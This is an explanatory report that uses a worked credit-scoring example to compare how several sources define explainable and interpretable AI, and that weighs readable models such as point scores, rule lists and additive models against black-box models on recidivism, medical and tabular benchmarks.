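# Explainable and interpretable AI, and how ethical principles become requirements

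## What is someone asking for when they ask an AI system for its reasons?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research and engineering that tries to let people understand why AI systems produce their outputs. Interest in it comes mostly from decisions that affect people's lives, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, or which defendant a judge releases on bail. Developers, the organisations that build AI systems, can meet this demand in two broad ways. They can build an interpretable model, whose working a suitably trained person can follow from the model itself. Or they can build something harder to follow and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. People use these terms in different ways. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies,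 defines explainability, the umbrella term, as the property of an AI system that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour.

Much of the argument concerns lending, where AI is already common. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. In the survey, 54% of the firms were piloting or using AI to judge credit risk, and 56% of the regulators put opaque models and lack of explanations among the top risks of AI in finance.

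### From past loans to a refusal

Lenders scored applicants with statistics long before anybody spoke of explainable AI. The practice began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large shops and finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which also describes how a scoring model comes about. The developer starts with records of past accounts, some of which the borrowers repaid and some of which they did not. Defaults are rare, so the developer has to go looking for them; a traditional rule of thumb asks for at least 1,500. From the records the developer derives features, the inputs that might predict repayment, such as income or the number of missed payments. A statistical procedure, typically logistic regression, then searches for the weights that best tell the good accounts from the bad ones. It treats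 a weighted sum of the features as the logarithm of the odds of repayment:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the borrower repays, each x is a feature and each w is a weight. The developer tests the result on accounts kept out of the fitting, drops features that don't help, and rescales the sum into a convenient score. The model is the finished rule, which takes in features and produces a score. "Learning" here means only that the weights were calculated from past cases rather than chosen by hand.

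Take an imaginary lender whose model has four features:

score = 20 + income in thousands of euros − 0.5 × debt as a percentage of income − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years of credit history

The lender has set a threshold, or pass mark, of 30 and refuses anyone who scores less. An applicant earns €32,000 a year, has debts equal to 40% of that income, has missed one payment and has two years of credit history. The score is 20 + 32 − 20 − 10 + 4 = 26, and the lender refuses. (Real scoring models are somewhat bigger, with eight to fifteen features as a rule, and developers usually sort a quantity such as debt into ranges and give each range its own points.)

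The applicant now asks why, and even with a model this small, there is more than one honest answer. A loan officer working by hand often sets separate requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and may refuse an applicant who fails one without checking the rest. The failed requirement is then the reason for the refusal. A scoring model adds the features together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Someone with the same missed payment and a bigger salary might well get the loan. All four features contributed to the 26, so it is harder than it first appears to choose one as the reason.

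The threshold is also part of the answer. Each lender sets its own according to how much risk it is willing to take, rather than taking it from the data. This applicant would have got the loan with a threshold of 25, so a complete answer would have to mention who chose 30.

An applicant refused credit because of a low score may take the refusal as a judgment of their own reliability, but the lender is relying on their resemblance to earlier borrowers. The Federal Reserve Board has published figures for the FICO score, a widely used American credit score that runs from 300 to 850. About 40% of new accounts that went to people scoring below 520 later went bad, with payments at least ninety days late or something as serious as a bankruptcy. For people scoring 760 or more, the rate was under 1%. Lenders have good reason to care about that difference, but about 60% of the accounts in the lowest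 group did not go bad.

### Black boxes

Anyone with the formula can check the 26 by hand. But the lender may later replace the formula with a model nobody can read, perhaps a neural network that uses hundreds of features. Credit records can supply that many. The ones the Federal Reserve Board obtained for its study contained 312 characteristics. The new model would still turn features into a score, and the lender would still compare the score with a threshold, but the applicant would no longer have a simple sum to check.

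Such a model is a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to understand and for one whose owner keeps it secret.

The complexity comes from how machine learning works. The philosopher Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but usually not the values of the numbers inside the model. In a neural network those numbers also interact, so the effect of one depends on many others, and a person who can see all of them may still be unable to predict what the model will do. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that one can always print every weight and activation in a network. The printout would literally be a full account of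 the decision, but nobody could use it.

Even a simple four-feature formula is opaque to the applicant if the lender keeps it secret. In 2007 the Federal Reserve Board wrote that credit-scoring firms typically gave the public only general information about how they had built their models and how well these performed. Publishing the formula would remove the opacity caused by secrecy, but publishing the neural network would leave the applicant understanding little more than before. The Board also described the judgement of human loan officers, which scoring replaced, as opaque, because officers differ in experience and can be inconsistent even within one firm.

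Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, holds that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when that person does not know what would explain its behaviour. The same model can be opaque to the lender's applicant but not to the lender's engineer.

### One refusal or the whole model

A person who asks for reasons may want them for one decision or for the model in general. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call these local and global explanations. Their simplest example is logistic regression, whose weights explain the model for all inputs. Anyone can also explain one person's result by applying the same weights to that person's figures. The lender's formula is therefore a global explanation, and the sum that ends in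 26 is a local one. A readable model gives the lender both, but with a black box somebody has to produce them by other means. Even a good explanation of one refusal may then reveal little about the next.

Suppose, to use Zednik's example, that the replacement model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. A letter that tells one applicant about their debts might be accurate but incomplete. Someone could read many such letters and never notice the pattern.

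Neither the formula nor the sum shows why a missed payment takes off ten points rather than five. That depends on the past loans, the procedure that fitted the weights to them, and the other features in the model. If people who miss payments also tend to carry heavy debts, the two features overlap, and one that predicts well alone may add little once the other is included. Investigators need explanations that trace a model back to its training data in order to guess where it will go wrong next. Sheh and Monteath complained in 2018 that researchers had largely forgotten explanations of this kind.

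### Who is asking

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that asking whether a system is interpretable is useless without specifying to whom, and they classified the people involved with a system by role. One of their examples was a loan application, which Zednik later worked through in detail.

The applicant wants to challenge the decision or do better next time. To do either, they need facts about their own life, such as their income and the missed payment. Knowing how the computer stores an income wouldn't help them.

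The loan officer has more mundane needs. Whoever enters the data must know to put the year first in a date of birth, or the output will be worthless. Whoever makes the decision must know whether a risk value of 0.794 is high. Officers also learn things about people that are not among the model's inputs, and Rudin worries that with a black box they cannot tell how much this knowledge should change the estimate. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American judges consult on the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

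The engineer wants to repair or improve the model, and so needs to see inner variables that the applicant can ignore. An auditor wants to know whether the model breaks a rule, and one decision is seldom enough to tell. A regulator has the same concern about every lender in the market, but has little data. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 24% of regulators collected data on how far firms had adopted AI, and 5% collected data on discrimination or exclusion by AI models. Past borrowers are easy to overlook, though the model learned from their records. Some may object to the lender using their history to judge strangers, and may not realise that deleting it can leave the model unchanged until someone retrains it.

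*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes these people's interests as partly competing, and an explanation that helps one can hurt another. In the loan case, an applicant who understands the model well may find a way to raise their score without becoming more likely to repay, and Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear this. Phillips and colleagues raise the related problem that a person who collects enough separate explanations may be able to reconstruct a model that its owner wants to keep secret.

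AI explanations have tended to serve engineers first. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which reports interviews with organisations that use these methods, found that explanations of single decisions went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. The people affected by the decisions rarely saw them. Executives sometimes promoted explainability because their organisation's AI principles called for it, and it could then become a formality. Research has also leaned towards engineers' needs. Of the 58 works that *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorted by the needs they mention, 21 were about debugging or improving a model. That paper also argues against inferring a person's needs from their job title, since one person can hold several roles, as when a loan officer applies for a mortgage.

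### What "be transparent" leaves open

Suppose the lender's board now adopts the principle "be transparent". A principle is a general ethical commitment. Few people would object to this one, but it is hard to act on. The engineer could publish the code, the press office could print a brochure, and a loan officer could read the score out over the phone, and each could claim to have complied.

A requirement is a statement specific enough for somebody to check whether a lender has met it, such as: "Every refusal letter states the applicant's score, the pass mark and the four figures that went into the score, and in a trial at least nine readers in ten can say afterwards what those figures were." An auditor can pull fifty letters from the files and count how many include all of this information.

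This requirement may not be a good one. It doesn't help the engineer, and it will need rewriting when the lender moves to a model with hundreds of features. But whoever wrote it had to decide what the lender must explain, to whom and how well. Until someone makes those decisions, the lender can't tell what the principle requires. A board also can't sensibly demand an explanation without some idea of what kinds exist and what each is good for. Lenders and their supervisors seem to want these decisions made. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of the firms and 79% of the regulators ranked clearer guidance as a top priority.

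"How well" is the easiest part to get wrong. Sheh and Monteath contrast a service robot, whose owner wonders why it took the long way round, with an investigation into whether a system obeyed the law. For the robot, they argue, a plausible story that the owner will accept may be better than the true one, but the investigator needs the true one. A refusal letter has to serve in both settings, because it is customer service and may also be used as evidence in a discrimination complaint. The nine-in-ten test measures only whether readers understood the letter. A letter could pass it and still misdescribe how a black box produced the score, which is why Phillips and colleagues treat whether an explanation is understandable and whether it is accurate as two separate principles.

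## What is the difference between explainable and interpretable AI?

After finding "be transparent" too vague, the lender's board might instead require its scoring model to be "interpretable" or "explainable". But specialists disagree about what each word means, and some treat them as synonyms.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed fifteen people from companies and universities who work on explaining language-processing systems. Seven said the two terms were interchangeable, and the other eight distinguished them. Ten of the fifteen described explainability as accounting for a model's output, regardless of how the model works inside, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself. At least two of the seven who called the terms interchangeable therefore also gave explainability a separate meaning.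 The sample is small, and most of the 94 experts the team approached did not take part. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, found that even researchers who distinguish the terms define them differently.

### One model or two

Rudin, a computer scientist, distinguishes explainable from interpretable AI by how many models the developer builds. An interpretable model is "constrained in model form", so the developer limits its form to make it useful to somebody or consistent with what people know about the subject. The lender's formula has several such constraints. It has only four features, and Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. It is additive, so a reader can see what each feature contributes. Another missed payment also lowers every applicant's score.

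A developer could impose only that last constraint on a large neural network and make it a little more predictable, but still nobody could understand it. Rudin therefore describes interpretability as a spectrum and doubts that one definition could serve every field.

Explainable machine learning, in Rudin's sense, needs a second model to explain the first. The lender trains its network on hundreds of features, then fits a short formula that imitates the network's scores, and quotes that formula in its refusal letters. The formula may look just like the old sum to the applicant, but it only approximates the network's calculation, whereas the old sum produced the decision itself. Rudin objects to calling such an imitation an explanation, because it can match the network's outputs while relying on different features. She considers "summaries of predictions" a less misleading name.

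Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) offer similar working definitions in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, but they define explainable AI as an account that is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They reason that if the second model matched the first completely, the first would be interpretable. This seems too quick, because a statement such as "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" can be exactly true of a neural network without being a replacement for it, and someone can check it by running the network again.

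Developers don't have to choose between interpretability and explainability. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) follows Rudin in defining interpretability as what a given person can understand from the model alone, but argues that interpretable models benefit from explanations too. The lender's formula doesn't show how an applicant with 26 points could reach 30. Someone has to work out that the applicant could do it by cutting debts from 40% to 32% of income, or by adding two more years of credit history. The formula also reveals little about the data behind it. Leblanc illustrates this limitation with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that give almost the same straight-line model but look completely different on a graph.

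### What it takes to follow a model

"Following a model" can mean several things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized machine-learning papers for regularly calling models interpretable without defining the word, and distinguished several of its meanings. Three of them are forms of transparency, which Lipton describes as some understanding of how the model works.

The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. The lender's formula passes, because an applicant could do the calculation with a pencil in about a minute, but the neural network fails. Statisticians call weighted sums linear models, and one with several hundred features would probably fail too, which is why Lipton denies that linear models are interpretable by nature. Decision trees are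 harder to classify. A tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, such as whether their debts exceed a third of their income. It can have thousands of branches but need only a dozen questions to settle any one case, so an applicant could retrace their own path even if nobody could understand the whole tree.

Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. The rule "ten points off for each missed payment" meets this standard. If the lender bought a feature labelled only "bureau factor 17", the arithmetic would be no harder, but the reader would not know what that part of the sum meant. Lipton also warns against trusting weights merely because they look meaningful. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

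Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, while nobody can guarantee in advance that the methods for training deep neural networks will work on a new problem. A lender that refits its model every month might value that guarantee, but it doesn't help an applicant understand the result.

Researchers still use Lipton's list of three properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by them and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But "algorithmic transparency", a term Lipton introduced to remove an ambiguity, has become ambiguous in the ten years since. Lipton used it to describe how a model is trained, while the 2026 paper applies it to finished models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. On a literal reading of the second definition,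 a neural network with published weights would qualify.

Lipton's remaining category, post-hoc interpretability, covers useful information about a finished model that may not show how the model works. For example, the lender could show the applicant past borrowers whom the network represents as similar. Rudin would call this explaining, while Lipton counts it as interpretability. Lipton points out that humans are interpretable only in this way. A loan officer who says "your debts worried me" is giving a reason after the fact, and may have reached the decision by a different process.

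Lipton concludes that a claim about interpretability means little until its author defines the term. For example, the company behind the FICO score has said that it builds its models with logistic regression partly because they are interpretable. Its staff can look up every weight, but a borrower who has never seen the weights cannot simulate or decompose the model.

### What, how and why

NIST, the American standards agency, defines the terms differently. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risk, states that transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST is revising the framework, so this wording may change.

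In the applicant's case, what happened is that software scored the application at 26, below the pass mark of 30, and the lender refused it. NIST's idea of transparency also covers the training data and who decided to use the system. How it happened is the sum that produced the score, 20 + 32 − 20 − 10 + 4. Why it happened is that the lender uses the score to judge whether people will repay, and a 26 means this applicant looks riskier than the lender will accept, with their debts counting most heavily against them.

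When the network replaces the formula, the lender can report what happened as easily as before. An exact account of how it happened would be an enormous calculation that no applicant could use. But the lender may be able to say truthfully that the applicant's debts were too large for this kind of loan. The output would then be interpretable in NIST's sense, even though nobody could follow the model's calculation.

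*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), published by NIST, argues on psychological grounds for distinguishing explanation from interpretation. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a person who sees a number forms several mental representations of it at once, some exact and some rough. People prefer to base decisions on the "gist", the roughest representation that still makes a distinction they care about. An interpretation gives them that gist, in light of the system's purpose and their values, while an explanation describes the system's mechanism in detail.

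Broniatowski's example is a car's check-engine light. The explanation for the light is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The driver can act on the interpretation without knowing anything about fuel, but the mechanic needs the explanation.

In a similar medical example, a system advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a patient with a sore throat. The explanation is a calculation that multiplies each symptom by its weight and adds up the results, giving a 5–10% probability that the infection is bacterial. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistance. Broniatowski suggests that developers could write separate requirements for explainability and interpretability,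 and eventually find separate ways to measure them.

The psychology gives good reason to think that a precise account of a mechanism will often be useless to the person it concerns. It is less clear that people can tell whether a given statement is an explanation or an interpretation. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a model recommends rejecting a prospective tenant who has never rented before. An assessor who concludes from the missing rental history that the applicant is a risk is interpreting, and a landlord who tells the applicant that the missing history caused the rejection is explaining, but their statements are nearly the same.

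Sources also disagree about which term goes with "how" and which with "why". *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, connects explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why", as NIST does. The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed tended to do the reverse, connecting explainability with why a model makes a prediction.

### Standards and physics

In their 2025 specification, the standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and use explainability as the umbrella term, so that companies can follow the same guidance whichever word a regulation uses. The specification treats both inherently interpretable components and post-hoc methods as ways to achieve explainability. According to a note to the definition, explainability methods may also help people form their own interpretations and need not always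 provide a finished explanation.

The lender's formula is explainable under this definition if the audience can do the sum. The network can be explainable too, if the lender attaches an account that lets the audience understand the reasons for its results. A definition this broad suits a standard but is less helpful to a buyer, who could write "explainable, as ISO/IEC define it" into an order without specifying which of the two products to deliver.

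In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use interpretability to refer only to a model's structure, and explainability to refer to its connection with what scientists already know about the subject. Newton's law of gravity, they write, would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value. Similarly, the lender's formula would be no harder to read if it added ten points for every missed payment, but it would no longer be explainable in the physicists' sense because it would contradict what lenders know about borrowers.

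Gambhir and colleagues conclude from this that models which are explainable but not interpretable generally do not exist, because a scientist has to identify some part or behaviour of a model before relating it to anything else. Rudin uses "explainable" for precisely the models that nobody can interpret. They disagree less than this suggests, since Gambhir and colleagues count a partial understanding, such as knowing how an opaque model behaves in extreme cases, as some degree of interpretability. But a reader who applied one paper's meaning of "explainable" to the other would misread it badly.

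### Two readings of one contract

What Rudin calls interpretable is close to what NIST calls explainable. In Broniatowski's NIST report, explaining the tenant's rejection means taking the weights of a logistic regression, inserting the applicant's values and seeing that the result falls below the threshold. For Rudin, a model that allows this is interpretable and needs no separate explanation.

Sheh and Monteath relay a distinction that helps explain the confusion over the word "interpretable". An interpretable model must itself be readable, whereas an interpretable representation is a way of presenting any model, readable or not, to its user. Rudin uses the word to describe the model, while NIST uses it to describe what the model's output means to somebody.

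Suppose the lender now buys its scoring system from a vendor, under a contract that says "the system shall be interpretable". The two sides can each cite a reputable definition of "interpretable" and still disagree about what the contract requires. The lender's lawyers have read Rudin and expect a formula. The vendor follows NIST's definition and delivers a neural network, with a sentence beside each score telling the loan officer what the score means for the application.

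If the contract says "explainable" instead, a vendor who follows Rudin can supply the network with a second model to explain it. A lender who follows NIST will expect a description of the mechanism that produced the score, which the old four-feature formula would provide. A regulation that uses either word without defining it allows the same disagreement, and companies may not discover it until somebody complains.

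| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | The developer has restricted the model so that people can follow it | A second model accounts for a black box |
| Lipton | Several things: following the whole model, its parts or its training, and also post-hoc explanations | No separate definition |
| NIST | What an output means to the user, given the system's purpose | How the system's mechanism works |
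| ISO/IEC | Inherently interpretable components are one route to explainability | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |
| Gambhir and colleagues | People can understand the model's structure | People can connect that structure with knowledge of the subject |

Going back to the word "transparent" would not solve the board's problem, because sources define that differently too. Lipton treats transparency as one kind of interpretability, while the Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, guidance from Britain's national institute for AI, treats interpretability as one part of transparency. It describes interpretability as knowing both how and why a model performed as it did. NIST treats the two as distinct, and calls a system transparent when information about it is available to the people who deal with it. A lender could satisfy NIST's definition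 to a fair degree by publishing good documents about a model that nobody can read. Afroogh and colleagues use the word for a model whose internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible, so publishing documents would not make the network transparent in their sense.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Quite a few writers have stopped distinguishing between the two terms. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes the difference but then uses them "loosely and interchangeably". It also claims that nobody disputes their rough meaning, which seems doubtful given how differently Rudin and NIST use them. Dhaini and colleagues asked fifteen people to distinguish the terms, then used "explainability" for the rest of their paper. If readers may not share a definition, it may be better to drop the contrast and say what information somebody should receive.

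Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, tries to save the distinction by moving it. The paper finds three positions in the literature that nobody could hold together. Some authors believe that a transparent model can explain its outputs by default. Others believe that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Still others use the words interchangeably. (Zhong chose the literature to suit the argument and did not sample it, so the paper can't show how common each position is.)

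Zhong proposes treating interpreting and explaining as things people do. Interpretation is making sense of evidence, and explanation is giving an account to someone else. The lender's engineer interprets when she studies the network's behaviour and concludes that debts led to the refusal. She explains when she puts that in a letter. The applicant then interprets the letter, perhaps differently from how she meant it. This is a sensible description of how people communicate reasons, and it allows for the engineer to be right while the applicant still doesn't understand the refusal. But the same steps occur with both the formula and the network, so the distinction would not help a lender decide which to buy.

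A lender needs to know whether the explanation for refusing a loan comes from the model itself or from a separate method built to explain it. A simple formula may predict repayment poorly, but anyone who repeats the calculation correctly has described what it did. A separate explanation of a neural network can be wrong about how the network works, so somebody has to check it. The same need arises in medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on AI that analyses tissue samples, argues that the distinctions matter when developers document their evidence or when a regulator asks what a claim about a model means.

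The contrast is therefore worth naming, even if the two traditional words describe it poorly. This report keeps the terms it has used so far. An "interpretable model" is one that a suitably trained person can follow unaided, which is close to Rudin's usage and to what most of the fifteen interviewees had in mind. "Explainability" keeps the broad meaning that ISO/IEC give it, and the short formula that imitates the network is a "post-hoc explanation". The lender's formula is interpretable and the network is not, though either may be explainable to a particular audience.

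This choice of definition has drawbacks. Readers of NIST's documents will have to translate between its terms and this report's. "Suitably trained" also leaves room for argument, because Leblanc is right that two competent judges may disagree about whether they can follow the same model. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks call their work mechanistic interpretability, although the models they study are not interpretable in the sense used here.

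## Can a model that people can read match a black box?

A lender choosing between its four-feature formula and a neural network would want to know how much less accurate the formula is. But the formula is a crude example of an interpretable model, and researchers have developed others that fit data much more closely. The fair comparison is between the best of those and the best black box.

### Models short enough to read

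The oldest kind of readable model is the point score. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published one in 1928 to predict which offenders would break parole, and doctors have since written hundreds for medical risks. Burgess's score gave points for being a "recent immigrant". A readable model can still be objectionable, but everyone can see the objectionable item and challenge it.

Rudin gives a modern example, a score that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A person gets up to two points for the number of earlier arrests, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, 2 means 73.1%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%. The model is a logistic regression with whole-number weights. Each point adds one to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by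 about 2.7.

An algorithm chose both the items and the points. It looked for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

average error on past cases + λ × number of items used

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra item, so the algorithm leaves out any item that doesn't reduce the error by at least that much. Finding the best whole-number weights is computationally hard. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier, but according to Rudin it tends to give inaccurate scores.

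Methods for building short decision trees and rule lists make a similar trade-off, balancing accuracy against the number of rules instead of the number of items. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. Older methods build these models greedily, choosing the condition that looks best at each step without reconsidering earlier ones, and can end up with 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, finds the rule list with the lowest total of error and penalty for length, and proves that no other list has a lower total.

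Generalised additive models are more flexible. Their formula is

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a loan, y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of repayment. The function g turns that probability into the logarithm of the odds, as in the lender's logistic regression, and b₀ is a starting value. Each feature now has a curve, f, instead of the single weight it had in the lender's formula. In that formula, an extra percentage point of debt subtracts half a point whether debts rise from 5% to 6% of income or from 75% to 76%. A fitted curve might stay flat up to 30%, drop steeply until 50% and then level off. To see how debt affected the application of someone whose debts are 40% of income, a loan officer finds 40% on the horizontal axis and reads the contribution off the vertical one. Adding up the contributions from all the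 curves gives the model's actual output.

The explanation of a single refusal is therefore exact, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model from Microsoft Research. An EBM builds its curves from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by earlier ones. It can also include terms for pairs of features, such as debt and income together, which a reader sees as a map instead of a curve. Neural additive models instead draw the curve for each feature with a small neural network, and *FlagGAM* (2026) uses rules.

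### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, she reasons, people could use the explanation instead. Any explanation that is needed alongside a black box must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

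This argument works best against explanations that imitate a whole model. Explanations of a single decision can be exactly true, but they leave out nearly everything else the model does, and Rudin doubts they are enough for serious decisions.

An imitation can also be right about the outputs and wrong about the reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool that predicts rearrest. Its model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a tool that used only those could produce the same pattern. (This would not show that COMPAS is fair, only that ProPublica had not found out how it works.)

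Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin's best-known evidence is a comparison between COMPAS and a rule list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. This is the entire rule list:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
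- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. That is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and Rudin believes people could follow it if its owner published it. She also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest no better than interpretable ones. Perhaps rearrest depends mostly on things missing from court files, in which case the accuracy of every method will be limited to the same low level.

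The FICO challenge is closer to the lender's problem. In 2018 the company behind the FICO score ran a contest where entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the contest's data. But this was only one dataset, and Rudin was a contestant.

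### The asthma error

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the most persuasive example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

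The pattern was real because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have denied them the treatment that made them look safe. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had spotted, so they decided against using it on patients.

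Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with pairs of features to records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees. Its graphs clearly showed the asthma effect and a similar one for heart disease. A developer who agreed with the doctors could remove those terms or redraw their graphs.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this error. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so predicting a lower risk for patients with asthma would have improved the model's score. Someone who knew medicine had to look at the graph to see that something was wrong.

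### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin writes that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, and offers a technical reason why accurate simple models might be common. Write L(f) for the error of a model f on some dataset, and f* for the best model in a large class F. The Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

or all the models whose error is within a small margin ε of the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

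On many datasets, neural networks, random forests and other methods score about the same despite having very different formulas, which suggests that the set of accurate models is large. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain one that a simple model can closely approximate. That simple model will then be nearly as accurate as the best one. Rudin presents this as a conjecture about what happens in practice, so it doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for a given dataset or that anyone can find it.

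A large Rashomon set creates another problem for the lender. Models with the same accuracy can disagree about individuals, so one model might reject an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved. The lender can't use accuracy to choose between them. Rudin sees this as an opportunity for experts to choose the model that makes most sense to them.

The set also depends on how good the best model is. Rudin suggests measuring the margin from the accuracy of boosted decision trees, which add together many trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. In 2018 these usually performed best on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan records). If a better method appears, simple models that were within the margin may no longer be.

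### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

A better method did come along. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a neural network that its developer trained in advance on artificial tables. A lender gives it a new application and the records of past loans, including which ones went bad, and it makes a prediction without further training. Its last step is a weighted average of past outcomes, in which borrowers who resemble the applicant count for more. This average is hard to interpret because a network with 53 million adjustable numbers computes the resemblance. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the version that followed in September 2026, which has 220 million.

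*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of 99 methods, as of October 2026, on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. The main measure is an Elo rating, borrowed from chess, which depends on how often one method beats another but not on the size of the win. The list also gives the average percentage by which each method's error would fall if it were replaced on every dataset by the best method for that dataset.

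In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), Baesens, Goethals and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Readable? | TabArena Elo | Error the best method would remove | AUC on loans |
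|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | No | 1,859 | 7.6% | Not tested |
| TabPFN-3 | No | 1,626 | 11.7% | 0.764 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,400 | 16.7% | 0.750 |
| EBM (additive model) | Yes, with effort | 1,254 | 20.6% | Not tested |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes, if short | 988 | 33.8% | 0.715 |

On tabular data, there is now a clear gap between the EBM and the best black boxes. By the usual Elo formula, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 97%. The EBM has not fallen further behind boosted trees, however. In the original benchmark paper, *TabArena* (2025), switching to the best method would have removed 14.4% of the EBM's error and 7.6% of CatBoost's. Both figures have since risen because the pretrained models have lower error than the earlier best method. Rudin's claim that interpretable models often do as well as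 black boxes was easier to defend when boosted trees were the competition.

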